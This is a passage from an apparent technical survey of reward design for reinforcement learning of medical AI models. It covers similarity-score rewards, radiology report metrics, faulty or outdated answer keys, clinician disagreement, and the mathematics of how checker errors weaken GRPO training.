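Liu and colleagues recorded the similarity scores during training, and almost all of them were high. BERTScore averaged 0.986 with a spread of 0.029, and cosine similarity averaged 0.903 with a spread of 0.045. They call these spreads variances, but scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.986 can't have a variance above 0.014, so they are probably standard deviations. They call it "reward collapse" when answers with clearly different meanings receive nearly the same score. BERTScore also varied little in their test results. On the pathology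 questions of PathVQA, the final model had a BLEU-1 of 63.61 and a BERTScore of 98.46. On VQA-Med, a dataset it had not trained on, its BLEU-1 was only 21.51, but its BERTScore was still 96.56.

Does it matter that the scores are so close together? If BERTScore were the whole reward, the narrow spread would make no difference, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 0.985, 0.986, 0.987 and 0.988 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, exactly as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues write that low variance leads to near-zero advantages, which is wrong for a reward with a single part. It is right for one part of a sum, and their appendix gives the derivation. If the total reward is $r = \sum_k \gamma_k R_k$, with weights $\gamma_k$, then

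$$A_i = \sum_k \left[\gamma_k \frac{\sigma(R_k)}{\sigma(r)}\right] \frac{R_{k,i} - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\sigma(R_k)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within the group. The term in square brackets is the weight that a component really has. Suppose the word-overlap scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the similarity scores one of 0.03. Although both have a nominal weight of 0.4, word overlap then counts ten times as much. In the run with unadjusted scores, the semantic part's share of the variation in the advantages fell to about 0.2. The policy was learning mostly from BLEU and ROUGE, the measures whose faults the semantic part was supposed to correct.

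The same division by the standard deviation causes a different problem when the answers in a group differ only in their similarity scores. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, exact match gives them all the same score and GRPO makes no update, which is harmless. But similarity scores almost never tie, so GRPO reinforces whichever wrong answer is worded most like the reference, at full strength even if its score is only 0.001 higher.

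ARMed spreads the scores out before adding them up. The program keeps a history of up to 2,000 recent scores and moves a threshold $T$ gradually towards a percentile of that history, apparently the median. It then rescales each score $r$ to $\hat{r} = (r - T)/(1 - T)$, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and computes the adjusted reward

$$r' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh(\alpha \hat{r})\right)$$

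with $\alpha = 5$ above the threshold and $\alpha = 2$ below it. With a threshold of 0.986, a BERTScore of 0.990 becomes 0.95 and a BERTScore of 0.980 becomes 0.15. A gap of 0.01 has grown to 0.8. In training, the spread of BERTScore rose from 0.029 to 0.104 and that of cosine similarity from 0.045 to 0.112, and the semantic part came to influence the advantages about as much as word overlap did.

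This adjustment never changes the order of two BERTScores or two cosine similarities. If "evidence of pneumothorax" scores above "lungs fully expanded" before the adjustment, it still does afterwards, and by a wider margin. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present keeping the order as an advantage, since a well-known result on reward design favours changes that leave the best policy the same.

The headline gains of about 33 points on tests from the training datasets and 12 on others compare the final model with the untrained one. The overall averages show that most of the improvement came from elsewhere. The right-hand column adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

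| Reward | Reinforcement learning only | With added fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 68.99 | 72.05 |
| Word overlap and raw similarity | 70.29 | 72.34 |
| Word overlap and adaptive similarity | 70.49 | 73.72 |

The starting model scored 46.07, so word overlap alone accounts for nearly 23 points. Replacing raw with adaptive similarity adds 0.2 points in one column and 1.4 in the other. These averages consist largely of BLEU-1, ROUGE-1, BERTScore and cosine similarity, and Liu and colleagues used the same networks to compute the last two for both the reward and the test. Two of the six tests avoid this circularity because they are multiple choice. With the added fine-tuning, the adaptive reward raised accuracy on them from 48.05% to 48.75% (PMC-VQA) and from 20.95% to 22.30% (MedXpertQA). Each test has 2,000 questions, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.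 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the text measures are not entirely fair to open-ended medical answers and miss much of their clinical correctness.

They also noticed that the policy came to favour kinds of answers that had earned high rewards before, even when those answers were factually wrong for the question. Their remedy was the extra fine-tuning stage, which exposed the model to a wider range of medical answers, including rare ones, before reinforcement learning resumed.

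### Mixtures still in use

Because each measure is weak alone, researchers often combine several. In *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called MedCCO on questions about medical images. For open-ended questions, the answer reward is 35% BLEU-1, 35% ROUGE-1 and 30% BERTScore. They chose the single-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE because their reference answers average only about five tokens. As with Med-U1 and ARMed, they also graded the open-ended answers with the same measures that made up the reward.

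Rui and colleagues' results on closed-ended questions are more informative, because a simple check can grade the answers. Training on closed-ended questions first and open-ended ones second worked better than mixing the two. For the model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5% on tests from the training datasets and from 53.0% to 54.2% on others. Rui and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two kinds of reward, since a yes-or-no reward jumps when the answer changes slightly, while a similarity score changes smoothly. But GRPO already standardises the rewards within each group of answers, so how often those rewards tie may matter as much. Many closed-ended groups are all right or all wrong, and these produce no update because their rewards are tied. An open-ended group nearly always produces one.

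The questions also needed repair. In SLAKE, one of the training datasets, the question "How was the image taken?" has the reference answer "CT" in some cases and "axial" in others. A larger model rewrote such questions to fit their reference answers. In the mixed training runs, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the training datasets' tests from 73.6% to 77.5%, a bigger gain than changing the training order produced.

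A later mixture comes from Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, whose method, MRPO, also trains models on medical images. Their answer reward is

$$R_{\text{ans}} = 0.25 \times (\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{BLEU-1}) + 0.5 \times \text{BERTScore}$$

and the method treats an answer as correct if this exceeds 0.6. To choose the cut-off, they had GPT-5-mini label a set of answers as right or wrong and took the midpoint between the average scores of the two groups.

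An answer that shares no words with the reference can score at most 0.5, which is below the cut-off, so "heart attack" can never count as correct when the reference is "myocardial infarction", however high its BERTScore. When the reference is "no evidence of pneumothorax", the opposite answer, "evidence of pneumothorax", gets 0.39 from word overlap and needs a BERTScore of only about 0.42 to count as correct. The cut-off also affects which reasoning MRPO penalises. If the answer counts as wrong, MRPO penalises every reasoning step that GPT-5-mini has judged invalid, by up to 2.7 times the normal amount for the first step. If the answer counts as correct, MRPO leaves the advantages of the reasoning steps unchanged.

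Jung and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the final answers instead of scoring them with the training reward, and people who checked a sample of its judgements largely agreed with them. Across eight tests and four starting models, ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.8 points, and MRPO added another 0.4 to 1.1. This is better evidence than Med-U1 or ARMed offers that training on a mixed reward can make answers more correct. But it doesn't show how much the similarity scores contributed, because the total reward also included GPT-5-mini's rating of each reasoning step. The ordinary GRPO runs presumably used that rating too, since the comparison was meant to isolate the effect of MRPO's larger penalties.

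### Comparing reports finding by finding

The case for similarity scores is strongest in radiology reports. The findings section of a chest X-ray report is a list of observations, such as "The heart is normal in size" and "There is no pleural effusion". Radiologists use fairly standard phrases but can list the observations in any order, and the text is too long for exact match to work. Partial credit also makes sense because a report can be partly right, which a single diagnosis often can't be.

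*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) splits each report into sentences and computes an embedding for each one. The distance between two sentences is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \cos)$. Each generated sentence is matched to the nearest sentence in the reference report, and each reference sentence to the nearest generated one. The Chamfer distance is the mean of two averages, the first over the generated sentences and the second over the reference sentences. An invented finding raises the first average, and an omitted finding raises the second. The Hausdorff distance instead takes the largest of all the matched distances. The reward is 1 minus the distance, summed over the findings and the radiologist's conclusion.

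Suppose two reports have four findings each and differ only in one, where the first reports a pneumothorax and the second rules it out. If those two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance between them is 0.1. The Chamfer reward for the section is then 0.975 and the Hausdorff reward is 0.9. Both penalties are small for inventing a pneumothorax, but the Hausdorff penalty is larger because it isn't averaged over the three matching sentences.

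Gulluk and colleagues tested both rewards on three models and two collections of reports. Besides text similarity, they measured two clinical scores that were not part of the reward. RadGraph F1 compares the anatomical structures, observations and relations that a program extracts from the generated and reference reports, and CheXbert F1 compares the reports' disease labels. The table shows averages over the three models for the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection.

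| Reward after supervised fine-tuning | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| Format only | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| Format and exact match | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| Format and Chamfer | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Format and Hausdorff | 0.219 | 0.515 |

Exact match made the reports worse, and the Hausdorff reward improved both clinical scores. On the other collection, ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward did best on average and raised RadGraph F1 from 0.234 to 0.254. The gains are modest and uneven. For the smallest model on ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward raised BERTScore from 0.339 to 0.367 but lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224, so the text became more similar to the reference even though its extracted clinical content matched less well.

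Another of their experiments suggests that some of the improvement may come from resembling a typical report. They had commercial models write several reports for each X-ray and kept the one closest to the reports in the training set. The selection used neither the image nor the patient's own reference report. Typical wording and findings still seem to earn points, even on clinical measures. With one of the prompts, the selection raised GPT-4o mini's RadGraph F1 from 0.081 to 0.105 and its CheXbert F1 from 0.695 to 0.716, although these are the best results among many selection rules.

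*SemEnrich* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) comes closer to counting findings. It sorts the sentences of the training reports into clusters of equivalent observations, so that "Lung volumes are normal" and "Normal lung volumes" fall in the same cluster. The reward is the F1 score between the clusters in the generated report and those in the reference, plus 1 if the conclusion matches exactly. In the example of the invented pneumothorax, three of four clusters would agree and the F1 part of the reward would be 0.75, a much clearer penalty than the 0.975 from the Chamfer distance. Adding this score to exact match raised ROUGE-L by 14.21% and BERTScore by 3.14%.

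The method works only if the clusters separate a finding from its absence. There is some evidence that they do. Gulluk and Gevaert checked the clusters of normal findings they used to extend the training reports, and about 99.8% of the sentences described something normal. Coverage is a bigger weakness. The clustering method that gave the best results in their fine-tuning experiments left 118,000 of 184,500 distinct sentences outside every cluster. A reward built on those clusters would give no credit for the findings in those sentences, which are likely to include the unusual ones.

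Even with perfect clusters, the reward would depend on what the radiologist chose to write down. Gulluk and Gevaert began their project because radiologists describe abnormalities in detail and often leave out normal observations. Suppose a reference lists four findings, and the policy reports all four plus two normal ones that are true of the image but missing from the reference. The policy's F1 score is 0.8, but it would have been 1 without the two normal findings.

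## Medical questions without one complete reference answer

When a radiologist's report leaves out true observations, a better way of comparing sentences can't make up for the omissions. One-word references have the same problem. A checker that knew every synonym, abbreviation and unit, and accepted an answer exactly when it meant the same as the reference, would still give wrong rewards whenever the reference was wrong, incomplete or out of date.

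### Checker errors and specification errors

A checker error is a mistake in comparing an answer with the reference, while a specification error is a mismatch between the reference and what the designers want to reward. For the pregnant woman with a urinary infection, the stored answer is "nitrofurantoin". Rejecting "Macrobid" is a checker error because it is the same drug. Cefalexin is a different drug, but rejecting it is a specification error because a doctor could reasonably prescribe either.

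In the earlier notation, $r^*$ is the intended reward and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward that the check returns. Let $m$ be 1 if the answer means the same as the reference and 0 otherwise. A checker error occurs when $\tilde{r} \neq m$, and a specification error occurs when $m \neq r^*$. A perfect matcher eliminates checker errors but does not change how often specification errors occur.

A better matcher can make the rewards worse when the stored answer is wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark from which medical students removed faulty questions, gives the example "Which cranial nerve is associated with chewing?" The stored answer was the ninth nerve, but the fifth controls the chewing muscles. A rule that looks for "CN IX" rewards this mistake in only one wording, while a checker that accepts all the nerve's names also rewards "glossopharyngeal nerve"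 and "ninth cranial nerve".

Gupta and Joshi likewise list wrong or incomplete references separately from faults in the checker. In their clearest example, from mathematics, the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks found statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In medicine, a perfect matcher would still have made most of ClinicalBench's wrong rejections, because they came from mistakes in the reference answers.

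In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) measured how often questions in the MedQA-USMLE test set are faulty. They had at least three US physicians answer each question and assess its stored answer, then simulated many three-person committees from these ratings. By unanimous vote, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong stored answer and 0.7% had more than one correct answer, or 7.4% in total. By majority vote, the share of questions to discard rose to as much as 20.9%, so the physicians often disagreed about whether a question was faulty.

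If the 10,178 training questions are no better than the test questions, the unanimous figures imply that about 750 of them are unsuitable, including about 300 stored with the wrong answer letter. Med-Gemini, the model under test, made a disproportionate share of its mistakes on the flagged questions.

Faulty answer keys may be more common among hard questions. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated reasoning errors, clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. One set of clinicians agreed with the key on only about 52% of the questions. The disagreements may reflect errors in the key, errors by the clinicians, or the clinicians' UK training, since MedQA assumes US practice. Selecting questions that a good model fails is a common way to find difficult ones, but it probably also selects questions with faulty keys.

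### Several defensible answers

The 0.7% figure for ambiguous questions is low partly because MedQA lists the options. For example, cefalexin can't be a second correct answer alongside nitrofurantoin if it isn't listed. Without the options, the reference answer has to cover every acceptable choice.

For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from 100 real consultations in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, physicians listed possible actions, about 42 on average, and specialists rated how appropriate each one was. The lists also mark some actions as acceptable alternatives to others. Building such lists is much more work than adding aliases. A terminology such as UMLS can supply other names for nitrofurantoin, but deciding which other drugs would be acceptable requires clinical judgement.

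Clinicians sometimes disagree about a diagnosis. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists' readings agreed for 75.3% of breast biopsies overall, but for only 48% of those with atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer). It also cites field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which clinicians' agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the reference answer for such a case is one doctor's diagnosis, a checker will often mark another competent doctor's answer wrong.

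Borgohain and Mariathas's own analysis covers advice in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. In 29,511 cases, two or more physicians judged whether a model's response met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two graders who each said yes at random at that rate would disagree in $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23$, or 35%, of cases. The physicians' disagreement rate was therefore lower than chance, but closer to chance than to zero.

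The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so correcting for strict or lenient graders would change little. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the individual case and noise for the remaining 81.8%. A larger panel would give a steadier majority, but a reference that records only the majority view would still leave out the disagreement.

### Facts missing from the question

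Suppose a question says only that a woman has burning on urination and asks which drug to give. Nitrofurantoin is a poor choice if her kidneys work badly, and doctors usually avoid trimethoprim, another common option, early in pregnancy. The best reply may be to ask about her kidney function and whether she is pregnant. But if the reference answer is a drug name, even a perfect matcher will reject that reply.

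Missing information was the most common fault Saab and colleagues found in MedQA. For *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, a practising physician reviewed samples from four question sets. One MedQA question depended on an ECG that the dataset doesn't include. Another sampled question, about the correct blade angle for a dental procedure, had four options that read "A", "B", "C" and "D". Nobody can answer that from medical knowledge, but a checker that compares letters would still grade responses to it without flagging a problem.

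*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) altered MedQA questions by removing either context or the correct option, and added an option saying that the information was insufficient or that no other answer was correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 96 out of 100 of the original questions right. On the two altered sets, it chose the added option 94 and 85 times, and gave a confident wrong answer the other 6 and 15 times. The prompt told the model that such an option existed, so these figures probably overstate how often it would abstain without being told. A training run that kept the original answer key would have given each of those sensible abstentions a reward of 0.

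Physicians also disagree more when a question lacks context. Borgohain and Mariathas found that in HealthBench, avoidable uncertainty, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference (an odds ratio of 1.01). This suggests that adding facts to a question would make its answers easier to grade, though avoidable uncertainty explained only about 3% of the total variance.

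Some training pipelines already repair questions in this way. In the rewriting step that Rui and colleagues used for image questions, a model predicts an expert's answer, compares it with the stored answer, and then keeps, rewrites or drops the question. A rewritten question must explicitly ask for every element of the stored answer. But the model does not use the image and fits the question to the stored answer, so it is unlikely to detect an error in that answer.

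### Guidance that has changed

Until 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that adults at average risk start screening for bowel cancer at 50. It now recommends 45. A rule can easily check a number, but one that uses an answer key from 2018 would reward the outdated answer and reject the current one.

A policy may well have learned the outdated answer before reinforcement learning starts. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight language models on 512 questions, drawn from systematic reviews, whose answers had changed over the years. The models' answers matched the outdated labels better than the latest ones. A language model wrote most of the questions and labels, so some of the labels may be wrong. Even so, an outdated answer key would reinforce this tendency to give outdated answers.

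*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could recall what a guideline from a given year recommended. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on superseded guidelines as on current ones. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but recalling a named old guideline is a different task from answering a question that mentions no date. Both results could hold if models mix old and new advice and can't reliably match it to the right year.

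Naming the guideline's year in the question keeps the correct answer from changing. The answer to "According to the 2016 guideline, at what age should screening start?" will always be 50. But this trains the policy to remember a document, while a patient needs to know what to do now. The prompt could instead include the current evidence. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests models this way, giving them an earlier recommendation with evidence from the revised guideline and asking for an update. In training, someone would still have to revise the prompt and the answer key each time the guideline changed.

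### Partly right answers and dangerous omissions

Suppose a question describes a student with a fever, a stiff neck and a severe headache, and the reference answer is "bacterial meningitis". The policy's answer names the disease and recommends a lumbar puncture but omits starting antibiotics at once, which could kill the patient. Even a matcher that made no errors would give this answer full credit because the diagnosis is right.

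Wu and colleagues found that omissions of this kind made up more than 80% of the severe errors in advice from 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up sources. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Nearly all the systems were better at avoiding inappropriate actions than at including all the necessary ones. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the general-purpose models, so at least some of the omissions came from how the models answered rather than from what they knew. A reward that checks only for a diagnosis does not encourage models to include all the necessary actions.

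A fuller reference would list everything a good answer needs, but a single pass-or-fail mark would then be too coarse. Whether an answer with three of four necessary steps should pass depends on what the fourth step is. Marking each step separately is better, but Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that a yes-or-no mark still can't distinguish an omission from a false statement. An answer that leaves out the antibiotic's dose and one that gives ten times the right dose both get 0 for that step. They instead score each criterion +1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. This requires a rubric for every question, and averaging the scores can hide the difference again. Two correct points and one dangerous error average 1/3, the same as one correct point and two omissions.

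### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even when the reference is correct and complete, the policy can reach it through bad reasoning. As with a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question, this is a specification error only if the designers also want sound reasoning. Designers of medical models usually do, because bad reasoning that happens to give the right answer for one patient may give a wrong one for the next.

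Questions about medical images make this easier to test, because researchers can change the image and see whether the answer changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. The first had no medical training. The other two had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. Zafar and colleagues asked each version 100 questions from each of four datasets, pairing each question in turn with the real image, a blank grey image, and a randomly chosen image from the same dataset.

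| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, random image | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

Training on image questions raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the right image and by 5 points with the wrong one. The effect was strongest on PMC-VQA, the source of this model's training questions, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the real image, from 25% to 44% with a random image and from 29% to 48% with a blank one. The model had apparently learned to answer many of the questions from their wording, and a reward based only on the answer does not discourage this.

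Zafar and colleagues conclude that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers ignore the image entirely. That conclusion is too strong, because the answer should stay the same when one X-ray replaces another if both show a normal heart. The fall from 48.2% to 39.8% is more informative because it compares models on the same questions and images. The model trained on text questions showed no such fall. But the study includes only one model of each kind and no model trained with a different reward, so it can't show that the answer-only reward caused the fall.

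The written reasoning was a poor guide to whether an answer depended on the image. The image-trained model claimed to see something in 70% of its responses, and in 60.9% of those the answer stayed the same when the image changed, compared with 54.5% for the untrained model. In one example, the models had to say whether the liver was normal, but the abdominal CT scan had been replaced with a chest X-ray. The text-trained model wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then concluded that the liver looked normal. This response earns full credit if the reference answer is "yes". The image-trained model did better, saying that it couldn't tell from a chest X-ray.

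One response to the problem is to reward the reasoning as well. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, had models write reference reasoning for six sets of image questions. During training, they computed an embedding for each reasoning step and used dynamic time warping to align the policy's steps with the reference steps. This alignment keeps the steps in order but can match several steps to one. The extra reward is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the total distance between matched steps divided by the number of reference steps. Adding it to the format and exact-match rewards raised average accuracy from 0.659 to 0.689.

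That result shows that the extra reward helped the model reach more correct answers, but not that its reasoning became sound, because Gulluk and Gevaert didn't test whether the answers depended on the image. Their reward also has the weaknesses of embedding similarity, including its poor handling of negation. And DeepSeek-R1, the model that verified the reference reasoning, can't process images. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a method for detecting abnormalities in medical images, targets the problem more directly. Its reward assesses whether the image supports the reasoning and whether the reasoning supports the answer, neither of which a string comparison can determine.

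### Questions with one settled answer

Rule-based rewards can be defended on the grounds that much of medicine does have single, settled answers. Nobody disputes which nerve controls chewing, and the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives one result for a given patient. When Saab and colleagues had physicians review MedQA's test questions, more than 92% had no fault that the reviewers unanimously agreed on, and about 79% had none that a majority agreed on. Training only on questions that pass such a filter is reasonable, and several projects do so.

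The reply holds best for anatomy, drug mechanisms, calculations with all the inputs given, and exam questions that list the options and state the relevant facts. It also holds for many diagnoses that a definitive test has confirmed, such as a genetic disease, if the question includes enough evidence to reach them.

Experts also agree on some treatment decisions. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, experts' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. But this figure appears to leave out actions that the experts considered uncertain, where they probably agree least. Physicians grading HealthBench also agreed about clearly good responses, splitting on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all the judgements of a response were favourable. This is partly because near-unanimous approval leaves little room for splits, but Borgohain and Mariathas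 still found a relationship between quality and agreement, though a weaker one, after excluding the case in question from the measure of quality.

Limiting questions to a specialty with little disagreement doesn't seem to solve the problem. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 specialties and found no pair whose disagreement rates differed significantly. The type of response mattered somewhat more. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about whether a model should ask for more context and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. A single patient's case can also raise both questions that have a settled answer and questions that don't. Doctors would agree that the pregnant woman probably has a bladder infection, that she needs an antibiotic and that ciprofloxacin is a poor choice. A fixed reference can represent each of those points, but not the choice between nitrofurantoin and cefalexin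 if it stores only one of them.

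## What checking errors do to training

A checker may misread a good answer or compare it with a bad reference answer. In both cases the answer gets the wrong reward, and the training algorithm gives that reward the same weight as a correct one. The harm depends partly on how often these errors occur, but more on which answers they affect.

### A group of eight answers

Take the man with chest pain and a raised troponin, for whom the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". Suppose the policy samples eight answers. Four are right: two say "myocardial infarction", one says "heart attack" and one says "acute MI". The other four name different conditions, such as pericarditis. A containment check accepts only the first two. A quarter of the answers pass, as in the first worked example of GRPO, so the advantages under containment are the same as there:

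| Answers | Perfect checker | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| "myocardial infarction" (two) | +1 | +1.73 |
| "heart attack", "acute MI" | +1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong diagnoses (four) | −1 | −0.58 |

The update penalizes the correct answer "heart attack" exactly as much as the wrong answer "pericarditis". It also reinforces the accepted wording more than it would with a perfect checker, because fewer answers pass.

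Every token in an answer, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage. If all four correct answers reach the diagnosis by the same steps, those steps receive a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.31, compared with 4 under a perfect checker. The update still makes the sound reasoning more likely, but with a little over half the strength. The accepted and rejected correct answers differ only in their wording, so the update also wrongly trains the model to prefer the accepted wording.

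False positives are worse. Suppose all four correct answers say "heart attack", and two of the wrong ones say "not myocardial infarction but pericarditis". The containment check gives those two wrong answers +1.73 and every correct answer −0.58. Training then makes the right diagnosis less likely, along with the reasoning that led to it.

If the checker rejects all eight answers in a group, the policy learns nothing from them. When half of the sampled answers are correct, a perfect checker rejects a whole group of eight only 0.4% of the time. A checker that recognises half of the correct answers does so 10% of the time, and one that recognises a tenth of them does so 66% of the time. These figures assume the eight answers are independent, which is optimistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, although part of it may only reflect differences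 in question difficulty. If the policy never uses the reference's wording for some disease, it can train on the question a hundred times and learn nothing from it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups with tied rewards, so it would drop such a question from training.

### How random errors scale the signal

There is a simple formula for how much an unreliable checker weakens training, provided its errors are random. A correct answer passes with probability $1 - \rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false negative rate, and a wrong answer passes with probability $\rho^+$, the false positive rate. The expected reward is therefore

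$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant $\rho^+$ at the front drops out. What remains is the gap between correct and wrong answers,

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards makes the gap in average advantage $J/\sigma$. In the worked group, the checker accepted no wrong answers and half of the correct ones, so $J$ is 0.5 and $J/\sigma$ is about 1.15. That matches the table, where the correct answers average +0.58 and the wrong ones −0.58. With a perfect checker the gap is 2.

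Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to predict the whole course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly and $\eta$ the learning rate. In their simplest model,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and a smaller $J$ only slows this. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. In this model, a policy that never samples a right answer ($p = 1$) also can't learn one, however good the checker is.

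They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on Python programming problems and flipping test results at random. The table gives the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
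| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction at the expected point, and training with a checker only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so the stronger claim, that a run with checking errors eventually catches up with one without them, remains untested here.

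The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because of $\sigma$. At the start of training, almost nine in ten answers are wrong. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers then gives a mix of 1s and 0s, with a standard deviation of 0.44 and a $J/\sigma$ of about 0.7. One that rejects 70% of correct answers gives nearly all 0s, with a standard deviation of 0.19 and a $J/\sigma$ of about 1.6. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight, because the second checker gives all eight answers a 0 in many groups. Late in training, when most answers are right, $J/\sigma$ is higher for the checker without false negatives, so the order might reverse in a longer run.

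Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. If a string-matching checker in medicine performs like the science ones and rarely accepts a wrong answer, its $J$ is roughly 0.35 to 0.58. By this theory, using exact match in medicine wastes computing time but does no lasting harm.

But the theory assumes that a checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. Synonyms break this assumption because the checker always rejects "heart attack" and always accepts "myocardial infarction". The false negative rate therefore depends on both the checker and how often the policy uses the rejected wordings, which training changes. In the worked group, the rate starts at 50%. If the policy learns to write "myocardial infarction"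 every time, the rate falls to zero, and the checker appears to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

### Experiments with reversed rewards and wrong keys

Most experiments on unreliable rewards have used random errors, with fairly reassuring results. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward for a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. Training failed when the share reached 50%.

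Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain good reasoning, so rewarding them does little damage. That may be true, but $J$ can explain the result without it. With 40% of rewards reversed, $J$ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and at 50% it is exactly zero. The formula explains the result for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B less well, because that model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30% of the questions, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

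The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect a whole group or single answers within it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two on Python problems. Reversing all the rewards in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so the signal shrinks but keeps its direction. With Qwen3 8B, reversals in up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point on average, although the uncertainty allows a loss of almost 3. Reversing the rewards for 10% of single answers instead lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that errors on single answers would only slow learning.

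These comparisons use 90 test problems and often only one or two runs. If they hold, they count against string matching, because synonym errors also separate answers within a group. Synonym errors are probably more harmful than the errors tested, since they recur. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy attempted a problem, and they note that their experiments don't cover persistent errors.

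One relevant result on open-ended questions comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained three reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They used each to train a policy and had GPT-4o compare the resulting answers. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, which is close to a tie, but the 65% model produced a clearly worse policy. A learned scorer makes different mistakes from a string comparison, so we can infer little about exact match from this result, but it suggests that training on free-text answers can tolerate some error in the reward.

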